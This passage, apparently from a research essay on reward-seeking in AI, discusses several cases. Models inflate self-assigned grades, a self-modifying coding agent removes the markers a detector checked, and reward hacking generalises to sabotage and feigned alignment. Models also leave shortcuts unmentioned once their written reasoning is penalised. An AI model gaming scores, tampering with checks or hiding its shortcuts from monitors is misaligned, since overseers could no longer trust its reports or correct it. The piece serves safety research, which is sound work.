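- In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

A false grade works like the delusion box, so a reward maximiser in the self-grading condition should always give itself full marks. On the summaries, Llama's reward in that condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. Being able to set its own reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the model's overrating, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the self-grading models overrated themselves by only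 about 0.20.

The experiment confirms that a signal the learner can set will soon stop measuring performance on the task. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the models learned by REINFORCE, which made high grades more likely each time a model happened to give one. A model could end up always giving itself full marks without knowing that the marks were a reward, as in Turner's account. The low accuracy isn't evidence of temptation either, because nothing in the self-grading condition rewarded a correct answer. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

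Self-modifying systems raise the same difficulty in interpretation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version, rather than having to prove that an edit will help as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In one experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop falsely claiming to have used its tools, and measured this with a program that looked for certain markers in its records. One version got a high score by removing the markers, which left the program nothing to detect, although its instructions forbade removing them.

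This is close to what theorists had predicted, since the system changed its own code in a way that corrupted its score. But the edit may have been one of many attempts, and a system that keeps high-scoring versions will keep successful tampering whatever the motive. Selection can therefore produce the same result as an agent that plans to seize its reward. This makes control harder, because a designer who has established that an agent doesn't want reward still has to keep the scoring out of its reach.

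### What else reward can teach

Rewarding one kind of behaviour can change others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used documents to teach a model about ways of cheating, then trained it in real coding environments where it could cheat. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the model became misaligned across all their tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and committed sabotage. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting.

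The last remedy, inoculation prompting, is relevant to Turner's argument. The model can still cheat and earn the same reward, but it learns something different when the prompt permits cheating. If training simply taught a model to want reward, that permission shouldn't matter so much. The difference would be explained if reward strengthens whatever the model took itself to be doing, which might be breaking the rules when cheating isn't permitted and following instructions when it is.

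It is uncertain how reliably cheating leads to wider misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction with open models, which learned to cheat consistently but showed wider misalignment in only some of the tests. Wider misalignment was greater when training left out a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the penalty, models cheated while their written reasoning falsely described them as solving the problem.

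Google has reported a similar effect in a training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

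If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. If it took 26% more by the end, it left about 46 of 126 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The first run was small and not part of any released model, but the comparison indicates that pressure on the reasoning probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

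The model didn't need to plan to hide its shortcuts. If reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned a lower reward, training would have made such reasoning less likely, even while the shortcuts themselves were still rewarded. The reward then changed the model's written reasoning without improving its behaviour. This also weakens one source of evidence about reward-seeking, since written reasoning is where researchers can most easily see a model thinking about graders.

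### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's aim, and Redwood Research accepts that it may not. They still disagree about how often this happens in capable systems and whether reward becomes the main motive. Experiments could test this by giving a system choices where the possible motives would lead to different actions.

| What the system wants | The grader wants what the developers forbid | Maximum reward now would rule out deployment | The score has no further consequences |
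|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task as intended | Sides with the developers | Turns the reward down | Behaves as usual |
| Reward on the current episode | Sides with the grader | Takes the reward | Still sides with the grader |
| Influence, for itself or for a later goal | Sides with the grader | Turns the reward down | Has no reason to side with the grader |

Højmark and colleagues tested the first of these situations. The second is an honest test, and the third would help distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. Each test works only if the system believes the situation is real, so implanting beliefs is more promising than stating them in a prompt. The most useful next step would be to run all three tests on long tasks, using finished models with safety training. These tests would also include a choice that matches Turner's definition, in which the system can have either the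 reward or the completed task.

Training experiments could help explain why models come to seek reward. If selection is the main cause, reward-seeking should increase as graders make more mistakes and tasks become more varied, because a general interest in the grader then brings more reward than any single habit. If Turner is right that reward mostly strengthens thoughts that are already present, the model's thoughts before it receives the reward should matter more. Researchers could remove most writing about graders and reinforcement learning from a model's early training data, give it the same rewards as an ordinary model, and compare the grader gaps. A much smaller gap in the model trained on filtered data would support Turner's mechanism. Equal gaps would suggest that models discover the grader for themselves because doing so brings more reward.
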